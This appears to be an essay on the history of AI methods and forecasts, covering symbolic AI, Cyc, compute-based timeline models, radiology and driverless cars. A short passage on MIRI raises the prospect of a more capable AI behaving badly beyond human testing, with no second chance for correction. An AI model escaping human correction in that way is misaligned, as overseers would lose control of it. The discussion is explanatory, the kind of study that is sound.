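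Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to do without most of this. His robots had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors almost directly. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. No layer contained a full description of the room. In a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argued that explicit models of the world only got in the way of simple intelligence. Critics took this to mean that machines should have no internal representations at all. Brooks complained about that reading, and Jordanous (2020) quotes his complaint in a history also titled *Intelligence without Representation*. He was objecting to the demand for an objective model in which each thing in the world has its own symbol.

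Brooks's approach worked commercially for simple robots, and iRobot, which he co-founded, sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. He expected researchers to work up from insect-like robots, but the most general systems of 2026 developed from programs that learned from text and had no bodies.

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argued that AI needed to combine methods from its two main camps, symbolic programming and neural networks. He blamed the rigidity of symbolic programs on an "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability", which he thought would be proper one day, but not while AI was so immature. He also wrote that purely numerical neural networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". Neural networks have since proved difficult theorems, so that claim was wrong as he worded it. In his defence,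 language models reason best when they write out their steps in words, which are a kind of symbol.

Sloman noticed that neural networks combined the old categories of "neat" and "scruffy" AI. Researchers design and train them with neat mathematics, but their behaviour on difficult problems is scruffy and hard to understand.

### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

Two large projects tested the hand-built approach in practice. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers based on logic programming. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by deduction. Its best-known language, Prolog, limits the form of the rules to keep the deductions manageable.

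Even McCarthy doubted that this would be enough. His example was a program given two facts: heating a can heats the bacteria in it, and heat kills bacteria. A person would conclude that heating the can sterilises it. McCarthy showed that a Prolog program has to go through a list of the bacteria and check that each one is dead, because Prolog can't reason about bacteria in general. He thought logic programming was useful but correctly predicted that it was "unlikely to dominate AI programming as some of its advocates hope".

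The Japanese planners had set unusually definite targets. They wanted computers that made between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, and a translation system that knew 100,000 words and was 90% accurate. The engineers built parallel computers that reached the lower end of the speed range, but not the translator or the machines that were supposed to converse and understand pictures. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that Japan had spent more than $400 million on the project and was offering the software free to anyone. By then ordinary computers had become so fast that there was little demand for special ones. The project met its main engineering target, but faster deduction did not lead to intelligence, as the plan had assumed it would.

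When it was new, the project had alarmed other governments and companies. Muehlhauser relates that American firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, to keep up. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly through expert systems. In 1984 Minsky and Schank argued that these systems used twenty-year-old techniques that cheap computing had made practical. The same year McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that inflated expectations could end in disaster, and used the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow. Much of the industry collapsed a few years later, which made the warning from these researchers, who knew the technology well, one of the better forecasts of the decade.

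Douglas Lenat began Cyc at the American consortium in 1984. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, and that the only way to give it to them was to write it down. His staff entered facts and rules, such as that people who die stay dead, in a logical language. Lenat expected Cyc to know enough in about ten years to learn mostly by reading, and in 1986 he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules.

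By the late 2010s, Cyc contained more than 20 million rules and had taken over a thousand person-years of work, but people were still writing many of the rules by hand. Several organisations found uses for the system, but it failed by the standard of its creator, Douglas Lenat, because it never learned to read well enough to continue learning on its own. Language models did learn from reading, without hand-written rules to prepare them. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed using a system like Cyc to check what language models write, a much smaller role for logic than Lenat had first planned.

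### Theory first or practice first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation in California, made a different argument for mathematics. They thought people needed a theory of how an intelligent machine chooses its actions before they could make a very powerful one safe, but they did not say that the machine itself had to reason in logic. They used chess as their model.

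In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside, because no machine could deal with moves that nobody can know in advance. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every possible game to the end and working backwards from the results. No real computer could do this, but from then on people knew exactly what a chess program had to approximate. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

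In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. MIRI's Nate Soares argued in 2015 that AI safety had no equivalent, because nobody could describe a program that would reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, even with unlimited computing power. He took this as a sign that people were still confused about the problem itself, not just short of fast computers.

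A formal theory of machine intelligence would have to deal with a problem that MIRI has studied. In this problem, a machine may build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will also act only on proofs, using the same logic, so the first machine must prove that whatever this logic proves is true. But a theorem related to Gödel's shows that a consistent system of this kind can't, in general, prove this about its own logic. The machine can therefore approve only successors with a weaker logic than its own, and the logic weakens with each generation. MIRI's researchers found partial ways around this, but none that they considered fully satisfactory.

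Chess is a favourable example for people who want theory first, because its rules are exact and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. For intelligence in general, a theory of the same idealised kind has existed since the 1960s, but builders made little use of it. Ray Solomonoff described a perfect predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. It weights a program of $\ell$ binary digits by $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten digits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. No computer can carry out the full calculation. Language models are also predictors, and some researchers see them as rough approximations to Solomonoff's. But the people who built them found the design by trying many and keeping those that worked, rather than by deriving it from his theory.

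Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, criticized this way of working in December 2017. He and Benjamin Recht had won an award at the field's main conference for a ten-year-old paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemists had made real advances in glass, dyes and metals, but said they had also believed they could turn lead into gold. He said alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affect medicine or public debate.

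One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Almost everyone used it because it made networks train much faster. Its inventors had said it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting around as the earlier layers changed. Rahimi said this had not been established. The following year Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation by adding random shifts after the rescaling. The networks still trained about as well as without them, so the explanation was probably wrong.

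Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied within a day that the comparison was insulting and mistaken. He argued that engineers had built telescopes before there was a good theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade because they lacked a theory of them, even though the networks worked. The reception of *Perceptrons* supports him, because a valid theorem about simple networks discouraged work on the kinds that later succeeded.

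Rahimi and LeCun could both be right, because they were largely talking about different things. LeCun's examples show that people can build a useful machine before they understand it. Rahimi cared more about whether anyone would know when it would fail. Many steam boilers, for example, exploded before engineers learned to build them safely.

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, published an essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that search and learning, general methods that make better use of growing computing power, later overtake these programs. His examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Brooks replied that the general methods still depend on human ingenuity, applied in a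 different place. Image-recognition networks, for instance, work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

Cyc fits Sutton's account very well, as do the scruffies' frames and scripts. But his essay objects to handwritten knowledge about particular subjects, not to theory, and he has spent much of his career proving results about learning algorithms.

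### The Mathematical Olympiad in two languages

Mathematics seems the field most likely to require machines to use formal logic, because one false step ruins a proof. In 2019 a group that included Daniel Selsam and Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge. They wanted an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students. The AI would have to receive and answer each problem in Lean's formal language, so that a computer could check every step.

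This was a sensible plan. The language models of 2019 wrote fluent nonsense, and only an expert could check an ordinary proof. Lean could check a formal proof within minutes and would reject any mistake, however plausible. But a program had very few formal proofs to learn from, compared with the amount of mathematics written in ordinary language.

Google DeepMind came close with this method in July 2024. Its system AlphaProof used a language model to suggest steps and Lean to check them. It trained on about a million problems that another model had translated into Lean, learning from each proof that Lean verified. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six Olympiad problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of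 four and a half hours.

A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, reading the problems and writing their proofs in English rather than a formal language. Both worked within the students' time limit, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The company Harmonic also solved five problems that summer with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, so the formal method worked too but was not necessary to reach that standard.

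Even AI systems that use formal logic give little support to McCarthy's old argument that machines should reason by deduction. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes the proof steps, and the logic only rejects invalid ones.

Checking AI proofs has become more important as they have become longer and harder. In November 2026, a research system that ran on an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had also worked through and understood it. Lean can certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement it received, so someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means.

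### Which claims failed

A machine does not have to reason in formal logic. Programs that write ordinary English can now prove theorems and deal with everyday situations better than any logical system did. A good proof in English is still a logical argument, but McCarthy's programme required the machine to store its knowledge in a formal language and draw its conclusions by formal rules.

The claim that builders need a mathematical theory of intelligence to make a capable machine is also false. Nobody derived today's systems from such a theory, and their makers can't fully explain why they work as well as they do. With a good theory, they might have built them sooner or more cheaply, but there is no way to test that now.

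The record is consistent with the claim that building AI requires some mathematics. Developers use calculus to train every large neural network and probabilities to describe its outputs. Rosenblatt's learning rule and backpropagation are both mathematical, but neither required a theory of intelligence.

MIRI's claim about safety is separate because it needs a different kind of evidence. One working machine shows that people can build something without a theory, but not that the machine will behave well in situations nobody has tried, especially if it is more capable than the people testing it. MIRI's researchers were afraid that someone might build a powerful AI without understanding it. LeCun's examples don't resolve this concern either, because engineers could learn from an exploded boiler and build a better one, whereas MIRI's researchers doubted that people would get a second chance with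 an AI much more intelligent than themselves.

A theory might not solve the problem. A proof of safety would apply only to the kind of machine it described, and MIRI's idealised agents don't much resemble a neural network trained on text. The proof would also need a formal definition of "safe", which is far harder to write than a formal statement about quantum computers. Testing and close monitoring may be enough without any theory. In January 2024 MIRI announced that its research had gone too slowly to succeed in time, and that it would focus on persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful systems. This was a forecast about the speed of MIRI's own field, and it doesn't settle whether anyone else can make such systems safe by experiment.

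## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Building machine intelligence requires computers, even if it may not require a theory of intelligence, and computing power is easier to forecast than ideas. This suggests a way to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does, extends the trend in how much computing a given sum of money buys, and finds the year in which an affordable computer will match the brain.

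### From the retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

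$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain played chess at about one-thirtieth efficiency. This is hardly an independent check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one-thirtieth is the value that makes the brain estimate match Deep Blue's computing power.

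The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec saw no reason to tie one up doing what any person can do, so he asked when a machine costing about $1,000 would be fast enough. According to his book summary, *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers had reached a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. They had to become about a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings. If speed doubles every $d$ years, the date is

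$$1997 + d \times \log_2\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx 1997 + 19.9\,d$$

Moravec thought computing power had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. The table applies each rate to his estimate of the brain's computing power and to estimates a tenth as large and ten times as large.

| Doubling time | Brain at 10 million MIPS | Brain at 100 million MIPS | Brain at 1 billion MIPS |
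|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 18 months | 2022 | 2027 | 2032 |
| 24 months | 2030 | 2037 | 2044 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years depending on the doubling time. Much of the method's appeal is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right decade. The choice of doubling time matters more, since it moves the date by twenty years with Moravec's own estimate of the brain.

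Moravec was about right when he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS ($10^{14}$ instructions per second) before 2030. In 2025 Nvidia's fastest graphics card for home computers did roughly $10^{14}$ calculations per second and cost about $2,000. But a home computer with that card does not think like a person, and Moravec was much vaguer about when one would. He expected "fully intelligent machines in a few decades".

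Matching the brain's estimated computing power does not guarantee human-level AI, as a forecast in Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* illustrates. He put the brain at $10^{13}$ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers about twenty years later. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, and people used it to model the climate.

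Moravec had a good explanation for some of the failures of earlier decades. Computers became far cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but the amount AI researchers spent on each machine fell just as fast, from $10 million for a supercomputer to $10,000 for a workstation. A typical AI program therefore had about 1 MIPS of computing power throughout those thirty years, which Moravec compared to the power of an insect's brain.

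He also forecast the method of building AI very well. He expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers got faster, and thought that big computers "at the factory" would process large training sets and copy the results into huge numbers of robots. Companies now train language models in much this way and serve copies to millions of users. Sutton reached a similar conclusion about learning twenty years later in *The Bitter Lesson*.

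### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same kind of reasoning beyond computers. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he fitted biological evolution, technology and future AI to one exponential curve, and described what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. He has long predicted that machines will match human intelligence in 2029.

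Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 to match it. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this prediction with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second. That is about 1/1,800 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain and a ninth of Moravec's.

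Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2014 study of famous AI predictions, organised volunteers to grade the book. He published the results for its predictions for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the text into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise on 105 predictions for 2019 with 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded every prediction.

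| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil had given his own predictions for 2009 a score of 102 out of 108 or, in another count, 127 out of 147. Some of the difference comes from how people divide up the text and interpret vague words, but it is too large for that to be the only cause.

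Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance. That is probably true of the bolder predictions, but nobody knows what score chance would give, and the predictions vary widely in difficulty. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, which was false, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true but easy to predict. Volunteers in the later round, described in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), were told to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. The percentages therefore measure how much of Kurzweil's picture came true rather than his skill at forecasting.

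The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions for 2019, all involving realistic virtual presence or touch. They gave the highest mark to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil also foresaw strong encryption alongside databases that record people's every move.

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil's predictions had been more accurate for software than for hardware, which is odd because he reasoned from hardware. Carbon nanotube chips were not close to being available, but neural networks were in wide use, and phones could transcribe and translate conversations. Few people would have expected this from the translation programs of 1999.

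### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, got his date from the same Kurzweil book. He told TIME in 2023 that he still saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, the estimate he had settled on more than two decades earlier.

Legg gave more detail in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). His most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020, which happened in 2022. But he no longer thought computing power would be the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms, and he hoped neuroscience and machine learning would supply them.

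In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow window when other experts, including the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed all the relevant fields, and that those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

Agreement among forecasters of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who have read the same books and argued with one another tend to make the same mistakes.

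Legg now forecasts "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

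His date has held up well so far. Whether it comes true may depend on which kind of AGI he meant by "roughly human level" in 2009. If he meant full AGI, his recent figures put it in the early 2030s, still within his old 90% range.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a neural network also has to learn. At his estimate of $10^{14}$ operations per second, a brain does about $10^{23}$ operations in its first thirty years. OpenAI used roughly that many to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but GPT-3 was far from matching a thirty-year-old person. Neural networks evidently needed far more computing than people do to learn the same things.

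In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her model had several estimates, or anchors. The main ones were for a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they differed in how long each practice task would have to last, from seconds to years. Longer tasks increase the computing needed because the network gets less feedback from the same amount of computing. One extreme anchor was the total computing done by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. Cotra counted only nematode worms, because all the other animals together would have added very little.

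Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She then forecast how much companies would spend on a training run, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. She multiplied these together to get the growth of "effective compute", and compared that with the weighted anchors to get a probability of transformative AI for each year. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

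By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. With the newer figures, which Crox put into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

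A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. Suppose that the target is twelve powers of ten above GPT-3, as Alexander roughly has it. The time needed to get there is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22\ \text{years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12\ \text{years}$$

Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in powers of ten. Cotra had expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Her estimate came mainly from a single study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. That is about a 1.7-fold gain each year, which would also have been much too low. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise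 for something nobody has built.

Cotra acknowledged this weakness, and wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had "spent the least time thinking about". The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed to the same passage and complained that a seemingly elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, and that her model was overconfident because it used single values for its most important trends.

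### Whether the anchors bear on the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the whole approach was mistaken. He said the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would give no date for the end of the world, because nobody knows what the required IQ is now.

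On this view the brain is one working design, and the amount of computing it uses is neither a minimum nor a maximum for other designs. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. An engineer who understood intelligence well could probably build it with less computing than the brain uses, but one who understood very little might need vastly more.

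Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it gave a rough upper limit on the date and was never meant to find the exact amount of computing power needed. They argued that if brute force with known methods would be enough by about 2050, cleverer methods could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance of how to build AI could increase the computing power needed by more than the model allowed, in which case the upper limit isn't safe. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he based this on his own view of the field, not on her anchors.

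Some readers also objected to how he treated Moravec. The essay includes an imaginary Moravec who predicts strong AI by about 2010. The real Moravec had given that date for supercomputers with the power of a brain, and a date about twenty years later for personal computers with the same power.

Alexander gives both sides some credit in his retrospective. Yudkowsky was right that the median was too late, but he had expected a new approach to AI to overtake the trends, and none had by early 2026. Progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters over a distance of twelve powers of ten. This is not convincing. A year is about 30 million times as long as a second, so if the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to the length of the task, choosing a year instead of a second covers more than seven of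 the twelve powers of ten. His result barely changes when he drops the other anchors only because the high and low ones happen to cancel out.

He is also impressed that the corrected model gives 2030, because many people now expect that date. But transformative AI has not arrived, so this shows only that the model agrees with current opinion. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and that the influential ones still lack independent validation. One of Alexander's readers suspected that the original median partly reflected what sounded respectable in 2020, and that a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would have led Cotra to adjust something else. This can't be tested, but the model has enough uncertain inputs to make such an adjustment possible.

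### Better than intuition, but only partly for the right reasons

Extrapolation was more accurate than intuition at predicting hardware and spending. Cotra expected billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 thought the most expensive run in 2030 would cost about $100 million. OpenAI had spent more than that on GPT-4 by 2023.

The method's dates for machine intelligence also look better than the alternatives. In 1998 Moravec wrote that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. In 2026 his few decades seems far more plausible. But extrapolating trends can also underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the figures he had published in March 2025, which projected existing trends to the end of 2026,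 were too low.

The reasons behind the forecasts have held up less well. Alexander writes that the improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", but by his own figures computing and algorithms contributed almost equally, with computing growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Legg was therefore closer to the truth in 2009 than forecasters who relied only on when hardware would match the brain.

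Computing power may also have helped produce the better algorithms. Researchers find them by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Legg similarly described computing power in 2009 as a tool for finding algorithms. This supports using trends in computing to predict progress, but gives no reason to expect AI to reach human level when a computer matches a brain's computing power.

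It may soon be possible to test the anchors themselves. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute will have risen by about eight powers of ten between 2020 and 2028. If AI is transformative by then, Cotra's typical anchor of twelve powers of ten was about ten thousand times too high, which made her date too late, as did the low growth rate.

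## Radiologists and driverless cars

Around 2012, neural networks became far better at recognising what is in a picture. Reading medical scans and driving a car both seem to depend on that skill, and people who followed the research soon gave dates by which machines would take over the work. Earlier forecasts based on computing power predicted what machines would be able to do, while these forecasts also predicted what would happen to an occupation. Most of their dates have now passed.

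### Hinton's advice on training radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped make backpropagation widely known in 1986, spoke about them in 2016 at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. According to the machine learning podcast Data Skeptic, he compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that is "already over the edge of the cliff". He said people should stop training radiologists immediately because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists in five years, though he added that it might take ten.

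The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton was on stage with Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and that nobody objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was about performance, from his advice, which also assumed that hospitals would need far fewer radiologists once a network could outperform them. The advice therefore required more certainty. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped training them in 2016 and the technology had been late, a shortage would have begun in about 2021 and taken another five years or more to correct.

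AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says Hinton predicted that AI would do everything radiologists do within five years. He had not said that, although his advice made sense only if something close to it was true. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he thought his timing was off by about a factor of three, which would change five years to fifteen and move the date to 2031.

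Even in this narrower sense, the forecast held up only for single tasks. In 2017 Andrew Ng's group at Stanford reported that a network had found pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. Snow noted in *Machine Learning and Healthcare* that by 2019 Ng was claiming that some models already performed better than radiologists. But a radiologist has to notice anything that may be wrong on any kind of scan, and no system had shown by 2021, or by the outer deadline in late 2026, that it could do this better.

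### More radiologists, and a shortage

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years, and he described "a huge shortage". Fortune put their pay at up to $571,000 a year. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expected the national supply to grow by another 26% over thirty years. American hospitals offered roughly 1,200 radiology training places in 2025, a record.

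These figures refute the advice more clearly than they refute the prediction. They also don't show that AI created the extra demand, since employment in American health care was growing anyway.

Meanwhile, radiology departments were adopting AI. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most deal with a single finding or measurement. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that a tool the Mayo radiologist Theodora Potretzke helped to develop saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image.

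The best evidence on accuracy comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one in which one radiologist read every mammogram and a second read only those that software scored as highest risk. The procedure using software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, close to the 50% reduction that would have come from using a single reader for every mammogram. The trial is strong evidence that software can do much of the second reader's work, but it did not test removing the first reader.

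### Why accurate software did not remove the job

Radiologists do a lot besides looking at images, as the labour economist David Autor told the *New York Times* (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2025). They choose the right scan, compare it with the patient's history, discuss the result with other doctors and supervise trainees. Some also carry out procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel while watching their instruments on a screen. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* pointed out that these procedures are much harder to automate. A Vancouver study that observed radiologists through the working day found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images.

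Suppose that software halves the time spent on images and changes nothing else. If the number of scans rises by a fraction $g$, the number of radiologists a hospital needs changes by a factor of

$$(1+g)\,(1 - 0.36 \times 0.5) = 0.82\,(1+g)$$

A 22% rise in scans would then return the number of radiologists needed to its earlier level. At 4% growth a year, that takes five years. Even if software did all the interpreting, eleven or twelve years of such growth would add back the work it saved. The calculation shows how a tool can be very useful without reducing employment, though it assumes that the other tasks grow in step with the scans.

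Cheaper or faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton has since acknowledged that he underestimated how much demand for health care can grow. In a June 2026 interview with him, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, the interviewer described something similar at a company's call centre. Its managers had once wanted calls to be as short as possible, but the average call was getting longer because staff now had time to help people properly.

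Rules and liability also keep a doctor involved. US regulations require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. A radiologist who signs a report can be sued over a missed tumour, and if software worked alone, the manufacturer or the hospital would probably have to accept that risk. But liability could eventually push doctors to use AI. John Halamka, a doctor who runs Mayo's technology platform, predicted in 2025 that by 2030 it would be malpractice *not* to use it.

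Combining a radiologist's judgment with the software's is also hard. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who works on AI for a medical company, asked in Knowable Magazine how to ensure that radiologists accept the software's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this combination in 2023 with professional radiologists. The software was more accurate than most of them, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the patient's history did. This could be an argument for letting software work alone on the cases it handles best, and European regulators have approved a product that reports some normal chest X-rays without a doctor. Radiologists may eventually have less work to do as software takes over tasks one at a time.

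### Promises of driverless cars

Engineers grade automated driving from level 0 to level 5. At level 4, a car never needs a person to take over, as long as it stays within a set area and the weather is suitable. At level 5, it can drive anywhere. Most of the promises made in the 2010s were for one of these two levels, although the people who made them did not always say which. The table lists some of the best known. Elon Musk is the chief executive of Tesla, and Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project.

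| Date | Who | Promise | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Musk | Complete autonomy in about two years | A car that could drive itself anywhere | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | Robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, by 2021 | Level 4 and mass production | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Musk | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, with nobody touching the controls | One successful trip, with a person on board | Missed |
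| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in large cities in 2019 | Level 4 on crowded streets, and permits | A limited paid service from 2022; abandoned in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | Level 4 and a very large fleet | About 1,500 cars in May 2025 |
| April 2019 | Musk | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Software that let cars already on the road drive unsupervised, and permits | None |
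| October 2025 | Musk | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | More cars and staff, since each still carried a safety monitor | At most about 60 |

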